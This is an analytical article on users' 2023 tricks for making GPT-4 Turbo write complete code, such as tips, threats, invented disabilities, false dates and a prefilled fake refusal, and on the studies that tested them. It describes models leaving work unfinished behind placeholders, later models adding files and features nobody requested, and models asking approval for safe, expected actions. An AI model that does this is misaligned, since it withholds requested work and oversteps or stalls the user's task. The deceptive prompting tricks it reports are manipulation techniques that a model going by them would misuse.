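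This programmer eventually tried a threat. The new prompt ended with an invented conversation in which the assistant declines to change the code and the user replies that a model which ignores instructions is useless and "will be tossed in the trash". The assistant then apologises and introduces the complete code, and the real model has to continue from that point. The programmer reported that this solved the problem, and called the method "pre-refusing" because the refusal and apology were already over when the model began to write. The earlier prompt had also ended with an invented opening line promising the complete code, so the promise alone was not enough. But the new prompt added the refusal, the threat and the apology at once, and any of them could have made the difference.

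Claims about high stakes often came with a joke. In another forum thread, *GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy"*, one user recommended telling the model that you are being held at gunpoint and that a great calamity will harm many disadvantaged people if you fail. A Reddit user who had built about six customised versions of ChatGPT with detailed instructions tried milder phrases such as "very important", but the model still regularly failed to follow the instructions. In the thread about refusals, somebody linked to the EmotionPrompt study, and a participant who had already rewritten many prompts along its lines said that doing so had no great effect on regular work but gave some help in one-off cases.

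Some prompts claim that the user has a fear of truncated code, the output the user wants to avoid. In *chatgpt custom instructions*, the developer denissergeevitch offers text for users to save in their ChatGPT settings. A later version includes the line "I have no fingers and the placeholders trauma", followed by an order never to use placeholders. The page reports about 7% more successful tasks with the full text, but the text also tells the model to read the chat history and adopt an expert role, so the figure is weak evidence that the trauma line helps. By late December 2023, Aider was testing a prompt that combined this fear with claims of blindness and missing hands and the offer of a $2,000 tip.

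Encouragement mostly meant telling the model to "take a deep breath", a phrase people had borrowed from that autumn's research on maths problems. Some users also said "please". One explained that conversations containing "please" and "thank you" tend to be friendly and productive, so the words might lead a model trained on such conversations towards a better continuation. The user added that this had nothing to do with the model's feelings. Another suggestion was to tell the model, falsely, that "for debugging purposes the limit has been removed", to counter its own excuse.

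One odd workaround was to tell the model that it was May, based on a guess that ChatGPT had learned from people to slow down in December. Someone replying to OpenAI's post wondered whether language models get seasonal depression, since about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere and a model given the date might imitate them. Users soon called this idea the *winter break hypothesis*.

Almost all the evidence for these tricks consisted of somebody trying one and liking the result. The programmer in the refusals thread estimated that the model failed about 85% of the time, but noticed that the same prompt sometimes worked on a second run. Suppose every attempt has a 15% chance of producing the full code, whatever the user adds. Someone who goes through five useless tricks in a row then has a

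$$1-0.85^5\approx 56\%$$

chance of getting at least one complete answer. The user will naturally credit whichever sentence was in the prompt at that moment, and has little reason to go back and try the old prompt another ten times.

### Theia Vogel's tip test

The tip offer began as a joke by Theia Vogel, a programmer who posts on X as "thebes". On 28 November, Vogel posted about ChatGPT supposedly asking for a tip after checking some code. Another user, Abram Jackson, wondered whether a tip would improve its performance. Vogel tested this and published the result on 1 December.

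The request was for the code of a simple "convnet" in PyTorch. A convnet, or convolutional neural network, is a type of program often used to recognise images, and PyTorch is a popular software library for building one. Vogel sent this request to GPT-4 Turbo on its own and with each of three added sentences, collected five answers per version and averaged their lengths. Mauran, in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, gives the wording and the results:

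| Added sentence | Average length compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| "I won't tip, by the way." | 2% shorter |
| "I'm going to tip $20 for a perfect solution!" | 6% longer |
| "I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!" | 11% longer |

Vogel also checked whether the answers were longer because they discussed the tip, but they did not mention it. According to Vogel, the extra text consisted of more detail and information. When Vogel brought up the tip afterwards, ChatGPT replied that it could not accept any payment.

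Both tip sentences also ask for "a perfect solution", which neither the baseline nor the sentence refusing a tip does. A request for perfection could easily lengthen an answer by itself, and a fourth version with "I'm looking for a perfect solution!" would have shown whether it did. The $20 and $200 sentences are otherwise worded the same, so only the difference of about five points between them can be attributed to the money alone.

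Vogel also measured only the length of the answers. A simple convnet takes a few dozen lines of code, and GPT-4 Turbo could probably write all of it without a tip, so the answers without a tip may not have left anything out. The data scientist Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2024) objected that a longer answer isn't necessarily better, because ChatGPT tends to go off on tangents. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* called the test a "new study" and claimed greater accuracy in its headline, although Vogel had not measured accuracy.

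Mauran also tried the trick, getting one answer for each version of the prompt. When Mauran asked about the best films of 2023, ChatGPT gave a single top-ten list without a tip and two lists, from different websites, with a $200 tip. When the question was about the American politician George Santos, the tip version added details of his indictment and of the election to replace him. The additions may have been welcome, but the shorter answers already included everything Mauran requested.

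### How many answers such a test needs

Five answers per version is a small number when lengths vary from one answer to the next. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed for each version of the prompt:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the lengths and δ is the true difference in average length the tester hopes to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the ratio is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed.

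Vogel did not publish how much the answer lengths varied, so the table below assumes a standard deviation of 25% of the mean. If answers to a prompt averaged 400 words, each would typically be about 100 words above or below that. The last column shows how often two sets of five answers to the same prompt would differ in average length by at least the given amount by chance.

| Difference in average length | Answers needed per version | Chance of a gap this large with five answers and no effect |
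|---|---|---|
| 2% ("I won't tip") | 2,500 | 90% |
| 5% ($20 compared with $200) | 400 | 75% |
| 6% ($20) | 278 | 70% |
| 11% ($200) | 83 | 49% |
| 45% | 5 | under 1% |

With this spread, a test with five answers per version can reliably detect only differences of about 45%. The true threshold is slightly higher, because the rule of thumb underestimates it for very small samples. Even if the $200 tip did nothing, a difference as large as its 11% gain could appear in about half of all such comparisons.

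The results fell in the expected order, with no tip lowest, then the baseline, then $20, then $200. Four conditions can fall in 24 orders, so this one would appear about 4% of the time if the sentences had no effect. That is modest evidence for the tip, though stronger than any of the three differences alone. But Vogel hadn't announced the order in advance, and other patterns would also have made good posts. If $20 had beaten $200, for example, people might have said that the model distrusts offers that sound too generous.

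Vogel's numbers are compatible with a real increase of 11%, no increase or a small decrease, so tips may still have worked. Collecting 83 answers per version instead of five would have cost very little through the API and shown much more reliably whether the first result was luck.

### Rob Lynch's date test

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, ran a much larger test of the winter break hypothesis. He published it on 11 December, and Willison (2023) reproduced his post the same day. Lynch asked GPT-4 Turbo to write machine-learning software without ready-made libraries. He used two system prompts, one with a date in May and one with a date in December, and collected 477 answers with each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% fewer. A t-test, the standard method for comparing two averages, gave a p-value of about 0.0000002.

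Lynch's figures also allow a rough check on the assumed spread of 25%. A p-value that small, with this difference and this many answers, implies a standard deviation of about 630 characters, or 15% of the mean. If Vogel's answers varied equally little, 30 per version would have been enough to detect an 11% difference. Five were still too few, because they could only have detected a difference of about 27%, and chance alone would produce an 11% gap in about a quarter of comparisons, instead of half. Detecting a 5% difference requires 144 answers at a spread of 15% and 400 at 25%, so Lynch's 477 were enough in both cases.

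Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, rejected the result. He pointed out that the answer lengths did not follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that the t-test assumes (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). When he ran a test without this assumption, he found no significant difference. CIO Dive also mentions that some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's finding.

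Arawjo's technical objection is weaker than it sounds. The t-test requires the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and averages of several hundred answers usually are, even if the individual lengths are skewed. The usual alternatives compare ranks, so they test whether a typical May answer is longer than a typical December one, which is slightly different from comparing averages. A few very short December answers, perhaps from the model declining the task, could lower the average by 5% and hardly affect the ranks.

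Other people's failure to find a difference could be more serious, depending on how many answers they compared. Van der Watt does not say how many Arawjo compared, or whether they were Lynch's answers or new ones. Someone who repeats the test with 50 answers per date would miss a true 5% difference more often than not, even with the smaller spread, so finding no difference would leave the question open.

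A larger problem is that Lynch used one task and one pair of dates. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the effect was small and "could well just be due to chance". The p-value of 0.0000002 makes random variation in the model's answers an unlikely explanation, unless something was wrong with the test. But Lynch could still have happened to choose a task or wording that produced a difference. Almost any change to the system prompt may shift GPT-4 Turbo's answers a little, so comparing March with October might also have produced a 5% difference. A better test would use all twelve months and a few dozen tasks, and check whether answers are shorter for the winter months on most tasks.

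Even if Lynch was right about the length, the date could hardly explain the complaints. The missing 212 characters are about five short lines of code in an answer of around a hundred lines. Users were complaining about empty functions and tables that stopped after three rows, and some had already made similar complaints in June.

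## Controlled tests of tips and pleas, December 2023 to February 2024

Vogel's tip test and Lynch's date test both measured answer length, so neither could show whether a longer answer contained more of the requested work. Four larger studies appeared over the next three months. Only one checked for missing code, and in that study a prompt full of pleas did worse than a prompt with none. The others measured which answers human raters preferred, whether short answers were correct, and how well a model kept to a length limit or wrote a news article.

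### Moving code without leaving any out

Paul Gauthier, the developer of Aider, already had a benchmark of 133 small programming exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was lazy only on the two or three with the most code to reorganise. He designed a new Aider test of 89 code-moving tasks to provoke laziness, and published results from it on 21 December 2023.

To find the tasks, Gauthier wrote a script that searched open-source Python projects for methods that were long but easy to move. Each method had to belong to a class with at least twice as much code as the method itself. It also could not use `self`, the parameter that gives a method access to the rest of its object, so it could stand alone without redesign.

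The script measured size in nodes, which are syntax elements such as names, additions and assignments. The test counts them to detect missing code. The line `total = price + tax` produces nine nodes, including the markers that record whether the program reads or writes each name. The chosen methods had upwards of 100 to 250 nodes, so the shortest were about as long as eleven such lines. If GPT-4 Turbo replaces the body of a method that has two parameters with a comment and `pass`, Python's command for doing nothing, the new function has five nodes instead of a hundred or more.

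Aider does not normally ask a model to write out a whole file. It asks for edits and applies them itself. In its existing format, called a search/replace block, the model quotes the lines to change and then writes their replacements. Gauthier compared this with the *unified diff*, the format in which the programming tool git displays changes. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add:

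```diff
@@ ... @@
-def greet(name):
-    return "Hi " + name
+def greet(person):
+    return "Hi " + person
```

Diffs usually include line numbers, but GPT-4 handled these badly, so Aider prompted it to leave them out. Aider then applied each diff as a search and replace. The two formats therefore carried the same information and differed only in how the model had to write it.

| Model | Tasks passed with search/replace | Tasks passed with unified diffs |
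|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments on 12 of the 89 tasks with search/replace blocks and on 4 with diffs, which is the source of Aider's claim that diffs made it three times less lazy. The numbers are small. If the two formats were equally likely to produce lazy comments, a split this uneven would appear by chance 1% to 8% of the time, depending on how many of the 4 tasks were also among the 12. The rise from 20% to 61%, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

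But fewer lazy comments cannot explain most of that rise. It amounts to about 36 extra tasks, and even if all 12 tasks with lazy comments had turned into passes, about 24 would remain. In some of the earlier failures, GPT-4 Turbo may have dropped code without leaving a comment. Others were probably edits that Aider could not apply or that produced invalid Python. Aider also contributed by repairing badly formed diffs in several ways. When Gauthier turned these repairs off on his older set of exercises, editing errors increased ninefold.

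The June model's results are relevant to the complaint that GPT-4 had become lazier. With search/replace blocks, it passed about five more tasks than GPT-4 Turbo, a difference that could easily be chance. But 28% of the files were too large for the June model's context window, so it could not have scored above 72%. It passed about 36% of the tasks whose files did fit. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore have been worse at this kind of work than the overall scores suggest, though a fair comparison would need GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same smaller files.

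Gauthier then added his combined plea, in which he claimed to be blind, to have no hands and to be traumatized by truncated code, and offered a $2,000 tip. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower with this prompt in both formats. This comparison is cleaner than the one between formats because only the plea changed. He did not publish the lower scores or a count of lazy comments, so the drop may have come from missing code or from badly formed edits.

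Without those figures, the test is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm. If the plea had no effect, it would still score lower in both formats about a quarter of the time. If it raised the pass rate by 15 percentage points, two lower scores would be extremely unlikely, even with a single run for each format. The plea could still have a small benefit, or one of its four parts could help on its own. Gauthier tested the parts together, so a distracting tip offer might have cancelled out a useful disability claim.

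He also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, but they did not work as well as the diffs. In an online discussion two months later, he said he had measured many versions of asking GPT-4 Turbo not to be lazy and to write all the code, and none had helped. Many of the workarounds in circulation combined a plea with such an instruction, but apparently neither was enough on these tasks.

### Tips and penalties judged by human raters

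*Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023), which appeared on 26 December, did more than any other study to make tipping respectable. It recommended 26 "principles" for writing prompts. Principle 6 is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" Principle 10 is to include the phrase "You will be penalized". Most of the others are more conventional, such as naming the intended audience, giving worked examples or writing "think step by step".

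The researchers chose 20 questions for each principle and used one answer per question from each of seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human raters judged whether the principle improved the answer's quality, which the paper calls "boosting". They also judged correctness, or whether the answer was accurate, relevant and free of errors. For GPT-4, the paper reports average improvements of 57.7% in quality and, in a revised version from January 2024, 36.4% in accuracy.

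The tip's result is in a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells with a row for each model and a column for each principle. PromptHub's *prompt engineering principles for 2024* copied the GPT-4 results into a table, which gives 45% for both the tip and the penalty. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported the tip's result as "an improvement of 45%", which sounds as if the answers became nearly one and a half times as good.

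Each quality value for GPT-4 is probably the percentage of the 20 questions for which raters judged the answer better. All 26 values are multiples of 5, as such percentages would be, and their average is 57.7, the same as the headline figure. If this reading is right, GPT-4 gave a better answer to 9 of the 20 questions with a tip, and the study does not measure how much better. A score of 100% would mean that raters judged all 20 answers at least slightly better, whereas PromptHub takes it to mean that the answers were twice as good.

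Nine out of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing what happened on the other 11 questions. If the raters found 9 answers better, 11 the same and none worse, the tip probably helped. If they had to pick a winner every time, 9 wins and 11 losses would suggest the tip did nothing. With only 20 questions, the result is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

Several plain instructions scored higher than the tip. Naming the audience scored 100%, the phrases "Your task is" and "You MUST" scored 75%, and asking for a detailed text with all the necessary information scored 60%. "Think step by step" scored 50%. These comparisons are rough because each principle had its own 20 questions, and some questions may have been easier to improve than others.

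PromptHub's table also lists a correctness of 86.7% for the tip, taken from the first version of the paper. The values in that column are all multiples of one fifteenth, so this looks like 13 correct answers out of 15. PromptHub describes the figure as an increase in how often answers were correct. If 13 is instead the total number of correct answers with the tip, the gain can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't show how many GPT-4 got right without the tip.

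Some of the published prompts added an instruction along with the threat or tip. One prompt for the penalty principle tells the model to explain the water cycle to a friend and threatens a penalty if it does not use simple language. Any improvement could come from the request for simple language rather than the threat. The tip prompts also include a request for "a better solution". One of them offers $300,000 for an explanation of dynamic programming, a method of solving a problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones.

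The paper's examples for other principles show how much the request could change between the original and improved prompts. In an example about avoiding bias, the improved prompt on climate change included a request for "both scientific evidence and differing viewpoints", so GPT-4's answer included the view that human influence may be smaller than believed. In an example about counting words, Llama 2 7B wrongly counted five words in "She plays football". The improved prompt used "He plays football" instead and included four solved examples, one of which was "Reem plays basketball", with the answer 3. The model then answered 3.

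In another pair, the question is whether "If you have work, just start working" is helpful advice. GPT-4 first called it helpful. After three examples, including one that labels advice to cheer up when sad as unhelpful, it changed its answer to "Not Helpful". The paper presents the second answer as more correct, but the question is a matter of opinion, and the examples showed GPT-4 the researchers' opinion.

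In *Numerous egregious issues with this paper*, posted on the software platform GitHub, wemoveon2 asked where the baseline prompts and answers were, who had rated the answers, and whether the raters knew which prompt each answer came from. Raters who know that an answer comes from an improved prompt may well prefer it for that reason. The critic also noticed that the published code sent each prompt to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times, and asked how the researchers had chosen which answer to use. If they chose the best of ten answers for the new prompts but had only one for the old prompts, even a useless tip would appear to help.

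Some of the data do not match the principles. The first principle advises against polite phrases, yet the prompts meant to test it were polite, including "Could you kindly describe the structure of a human cell, please?" GPT-4 scored 5% on this principle, or one question in 20. Another principle, which has the model ask the user questions until it knows enough, scored 100%. wemoveon2 pointed out that the published code never sends the model any replies from the user, so it could not have produced the conversations in the data.

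Bsharat and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested a limited selection of questions and that different raters might judge differently. PromptHub, though generally enthusiastic, thought weak starting prompts had inflated some of the gains. Together, these problems make the 45% figure very weak evidence about tips. The raters may have had good reasons for preferring some answers, but the study cannot separate the effect of offering money from the effect of asking for a better solution, or either one from the effect of how the comparison was run.

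### Right and wrong answers with a tip

A test with known right answers does not depend on raters' preferences. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave models 11 tasks. Most ask for a label, such as whether a film review is positive, a tweet is sarcastic or a sentence is grammatical, and one asks for the answer to a school-level maths problem. The researchers ran each of 24 prompt versions on 11,000 questions across the tasks, at temperature zero.

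They based the tip sentences on Vogel's post. One was "I won't tip by the way", and the others promised $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 "for a perfect response". The baseline didn't mention a tip. All of these prompts asked the model to write its answer as a Python list so a program could read it. The table shows the share of correct answers. "ChatGPT" here is the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

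| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Won't tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed. The tip conditions, including the refusal to tip, scored 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points below the baseline, or about 33 to 66 fewer right answers out of 11,000. Starting the prompt with "Hello." gave 78.0%, which differed from the baseline as much as any tip condition did. The test could detect larger effects, since asking for the answer in CSV, a simple format for tables, lowered accuracy to 73.2%.

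Individual answers changed much more than overall accuracy. Adding a space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but about as many became right as became wrong. The size of the tip also affected which questions ChatGPT got right, without improving its accuracy. Salinas and Morstatter compared the pattern of right and wrong answers across prompts and found that ChatGPT's pattern differed more from the "won't tip" version as the amount increased.

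Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, is the exception. A $10 tip raised its accuracy by 10.8 points, or nearly 1,200 more right answers, far more than chance could explain. But the promise of money may not have been the cause. Turning the question into a command, such as "Select the best label", raised accuracy to 49.4%, and asking for the answer in the data format JSON raised it to 46.1%, so this model was evidently sensitive to phrasing. The tip sentences also included a demand for "a perfect response", the same confound as in Vogel's test. And the $1,000 tip did worse than the $1 tip, which would be unlikely if money itself were responsible.

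The larger Llama models did not show this gain. Llama 2 70B lost accuracy with every sentence about tips, and at $1,000 it was 8.1 points below the baseline. All three Llama models did steadily worse as the offer rose from $10 to $100 to $1,000, each losing between 4.1 and 4.8 points in total. The sentences differ only in the amount, so the amount seems to have affected accuracy. Vogel had found longer answers with a larger tip, but on these tasks larger tips mostly came with more mistakes, contrary to what Salinas and Morstatter had expected.

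In a direct reply to Bsharat and colleagues, the researchers reported that adding a tip or leaving out "thank you" made much less difference than that study had found, except for a large effect on Llama 2 7B. They attributed the contrast to their method of scoring answers against known labels instead of asking people to judge them. The models and questions also differed, so the earlier gains may still have been real. But the results count against the general advice to add a tip, because a user following it would have gained nothing with ChatGPT and lost accuracy with Llama 2 70B.

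Salinas and Morstatter acknowledged that results might differ for open-ended questions. A label such as "sarcastic" is too short for a model to leave unfinished, and the prompt for the grammar task tells the model not to explain its answer. Only the maths task requires the model to write out its reasoning. A tip could make no difference on these tasks and still lead GPT-4 Turbo to write out a long program in full.

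### Stories of exactly 200 characters

Max Woolf, the data scientist who had objected that longer answers are not necessarily better, ran experiments in February 2024. He had a "strong hunch" that tips worked, because a tip in one of his earlier prompts had seemed to make ChatGPT follow the prompt's instructions consistently. To test this, he chose a requirement that a program could check exactly.

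Woolf asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. With no length limit, its stories averaged 1,834 characters. He then asked for exactly 200 characters, and generated 100 stories without an incentive and 100 with each of 18 incentives. Nine were rewards, including tips of $500 and $1,000, a $100,000 bonus, world peace, entry into Heaven and a proud mother. The other nine were penalties, including fines, job loss, abandonment by friends and death, which he tried in both ordinary letters and capitals.

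For every incentive he calculated the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(L_k-200)^2,$$

where *L*ₖ is the length of story *k* and *n* is the number of stories. A story of 250 characters adds 2,500 to the sum, and one of 300 characters adds 10,000. Squaring makes the measure very sensitive to a few long stories. If 99 stories hit the target and one runs to 1,000 characters, the error is 6,400, the same as if all 100 stories had missed by 80. Two incentives can therefore get very different scores because of one or two runaway stories.

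The results had no obvious order. The $500 tip and the $100,000 bonus reduced the error. Stories written with the offer of a $1,000 tip clustered closer to 200 characters, but a few very long ones raised their average. The promise of world peace did best among the rewards. A death threat did much better in capitals than in ordinary letters, and the threat of a $1,000 fine did better than either version.

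Woolf also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of lengths instead of only their averages. Most of the p-values were high. A few fell below 0.05, but about one would do so by chance even if none of the 18 incentives had any effect, and Woolf warned that picking out those few would be p-hacking.

He then tested 100 pairs of incentives, combining one of nine rewards or no reward with one of nine penalties or no penalty. He generated 30 stories for each pair, chose the six pairs with the lowest error and generated 200 stories for each of those. The second test was a sensible precaution, since a pair could have done well in the first by luck. The best pair promised true love for following all the constraints and threatened that all friends would leave if the model did not. All six pairs kept the average length close to 200 characters, though each still produced some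 far longer stories.

Even for the pairs that passed, the effect of the incentive is confounded with that of a reminder to obey the limit. All the rewards apply only if the response "follows all constraints", and the penalties apply if it does not. Testing a prompt that only repeated "Follow all constraints" would have shown how much of any improvement came from the reminder.

Woolf's second experiment measured quality. He had GPT-4 Turbo write a two-paragraph news article about kittens learning to play beach volleyball with Taylor Swift, once for each of the 100 pairs of incentives. GPT-4 then judged each article in the role of a newspaper's editor-in-chief. It could answer only "Yes", meaning the article needed no edits, or "No". The score was the probability it gave to "Yes", multiplied by 100.

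This time he saw no pattern. The highest score, 95, went to the pair that promised a proud mother and threatened the loss of a job, both of which had done badly in the length experiment. One of the highest-scoring articles came from the prompt with no incentive. Each incentive appeared in ten of the 100 articles, so a very strong effect should have shown up across a row or column of the grid, but ten articles are too few to detect a modest one. The scores also depend on how a single model rates writing.

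Woolf called the evidence on tips and threats "currently inconclusive", but maintained that there was something to find and that he needed larger samples. That is a fair reading, since the length experiment gave some hints of an effect but no reliable ranking of incentives, and the quality experiment gave no hint of an effect.

In the online discussion of Woolf's post, Gauthier objected that the experiments did not address the problem that had made tipping popular, which was that GPT-4 Turbo left out code. Woolf had tested stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which nobody had accused of laziness, and short articles by GPT-4 Turbo, although the complaints about that model concerned long outputs. The 200-character limit also rewarded a model for stopping early, the opposite of what those users wanted. Another participant thought the limit unsuitable because language models cannot easily count characters.

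The objection applies especially to the article experiment. Woolf used the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which Aider's benchmark had found even lazier than its predecessor, according to *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. This made the model suitable for testing workarounds, but it was unlikely to leave anything out of two paragraphs about kittens.

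The same objection applies to most of the evidence from these months. The table includes Vogel's test for comparison. None of these tests shows what a tip alone does to a lazy answer. Only Aider's test measured completeness, and it combined a tip with three other claims.

| Test | Model | Outcome measured | Result with a tip or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel | GPT-4 Turbo | Length | 11% longer with $200, from five answers per version |
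| Aider | GPT-4 Turbo | Completeness, along with whether the edits produced valid code | Lower scores in both edit formats |
| Bsharat and colleagues | GPT-4 and six others | Quality and correctness, judged by people | GPT-4's answers probably judged better on 9 of 20 questions with a tip |
| Salinas and Morstatter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Correctness | 78.1–78.3% with a tip, 78.6% without |
| Salinas and Morstatter | Llama 2 7B | Correctness | 47.8–52.6% with a tip, 41.8% without |
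| Salinas and Morstatter | Llama 2 13B | Correctness | 52.0–57.9% with a tip, 57.7% without |
| Salinas and Morstatter | Llama 2 70B | Correctness | 56.9–62.1% with a tip, 65.0% without |
| Woolf, stories | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Length, as distance from 200 characters | Inconclusive |
| Woolf, articles | GPT-4 Turbo | Writing quality, judged by GPT-4 | No pattern |

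## How providers changed their models and their prompting advice from 2024

While researchers were testing tips and pleas, OpenAI updated the model that people had complained about, releasing a new version of GPT-4 Turbo for developers on 25 January 2024. OpenAI wrote in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that this version completed tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly", and that the company hoped to reduce cases of "laziness". If the update had worked, the workarounds would have been unnecessary about two months after they became popular.

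OpenAI published no measurements of the improvement, such as a count of unfinished tasks before and after the update, although the same announcement included benchmark scores for two unrelated models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI also did not explain what it had fixed. The company also introduced a model name that would always point to the latest preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so developers who used it could get a different model from one month to the next without changing anything. If one of them added a tip offer and got fuller answers a few weeks later, a new model might have been the reason.

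Sam Altman then said on 4 February that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", also without giving figures. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, mentions users with the opposite problem, including one who asked for three or four sentences at most and received a paragraph of ten. Training the model to write more in general would have helped the programmers but made things worse for this user.

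### Aider's results after the fix

Aider's benchmark of code-moving tasks gave little support to OpenAI's claim. Aider had already found the January version lazier than the one it replaced. In April 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which passed only 34% of Aider's tasks, or about 30 of 89. The November 2023 version had passed 61% with the better of Aider's two edit formats. The gap of 24 tasks is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from edits in the wrong format, which also count as failures, but the gap is hard to reconcile with a model that finishes its work more often.

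Altman could still have been right about ChatGPT. Aider tested the model through the API, on one kind of task, and OpenAI may have improved the model's answers to other requests, such as those for tables and lists. Nobody published a test that would show whether it did.

By July, Aider had the reverse problem with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote so much code that its answers often reached the limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Gauthier changed Aider so that the model could continue in another response, and the model's score on the same benchmark rose from 55.1% to 64.0%, a gain of eight tasks. This software change, which involved no plea or tip, would not have fixed GPT-4 Turbo's placeholders, because a length limit did not cause them.

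### What the official guides recommend

In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model it released in April 2025, OpenAI told developers that capital letters and incentives such as bribes or tips were generally unnecessary. It advised starting without them and adding them only if a prompt needed them. It also warned that if an existing prompt contained them, GPT-4.1 might follow the instruction in question too strictly, though it published no test of this.

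The guide's main remedy for unfinished work was to tell the model plainly to keep going until it had completely resolved the user's request, and to end its turn only when it was sure the problem was solved. Two other recommended instructions were to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. Together, the three instructions raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by close to 20%. OpenAI did not report how much of this came from the instruction to persist.

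This result differs from Gauthier's experience with GPT-4 Turbo, which did no better when he told it to write all the code. GPT-4.1 may have followed instructions better, but the tasks also differed. In SWE-bench, the model works in many steps and can stop too early at any of them, while Aider's test asked for one long edit. The guide also describes a remaining weakness similar to the complaints of 2023. In isolated cases, GPT-4.1 resisted producing very long, repetitive output, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. OpenAI suggested strongly instructing it to write everything out or splitting up the job.

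In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic still recommended encouragement, suggesting the prompt "Don't hold back. Give it your all." for designing web pages. This resembles the emotional prompts in the EmotionPrompt study. In the same passage, Anthropic also suggested asking for "as many relevant features and interactions as possible", which describes the desired result. It did not report which of the two helped more.

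By late 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* had an entry headed "Tune anti-laziness prompting", which recommended cutting back instructions that had once pushed the model to be more thorough. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so an old instruction may make them use a tool, such as web search, unnecessarily. Anthropic advises developers to "soften any aggressive language", for example by replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". The same two models also tend to add files and features that nobody requested.

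This advice concerns capital letters and commands, mostly about tools, and doesn't mention tips or invented disabilities. Anthropic also tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. Its newer models can still leave work unfinished. Its guide to Claude Haiku 5.5 lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic, and the topics for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, include finishing long tasks.

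Anthropic recommends giving reasons for instructions. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that software will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. Claiming a disability in a prompt may work in a similar way, but the reasons Anthropic recommends giving are meant to be true. The company also recommends making direct requests instead of hinting. If a user asks Claude to "suggest some changes", it may only suggest them, whereas "Change this function" leads it to make the changes.

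One workaround from 2023 was to invent a refusal and apology for the model to continue from. This no longer works on Claude models from version 4.6 on, which return an error if the last message in the prompt is a partly written answer. Anthropic suggests giving a clear instruction instead.

OpenAI's current advice still includes forceful instructions to finish the job. *Using GPT-6* offers developers a sample prompt that tells the model to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", and another that includes the words "Do not settle for a partial or 'helpful enough' solution". These prompts now address a different problem. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question when the answer could affect the result, so the user may come back to a question instead of finished work. On small coding tasks, however, it tends to run more tests than necessary.

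OpenAI has also found that long, repetitive prompts can hurt performance. In a sample of internal tests with coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. The company removed repeated instructions and examples and simplified tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of forceful wording. The closest the guide comes to addressing forceful wording is a warning that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.

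Google gives similar advice but is less specific about pleas. Google Cloud warns that its Gemini 3 models may follow a blanket instruction such as "do not guess" so strictly that they fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Tom's Guide quotes Google's recommendation to give Gemini 3 "direct, clear instructions". Schmid (2025), in *Gemini 3 Prompting*, describes a preference for "directness over persuasion", which would count against tips and pleas, but his post is a set of personal working rules and includes no test. Google's more general guide, *Prompt design strategies*, covers instructions, examples and context but doesn't discuss tips or emotional appeals.

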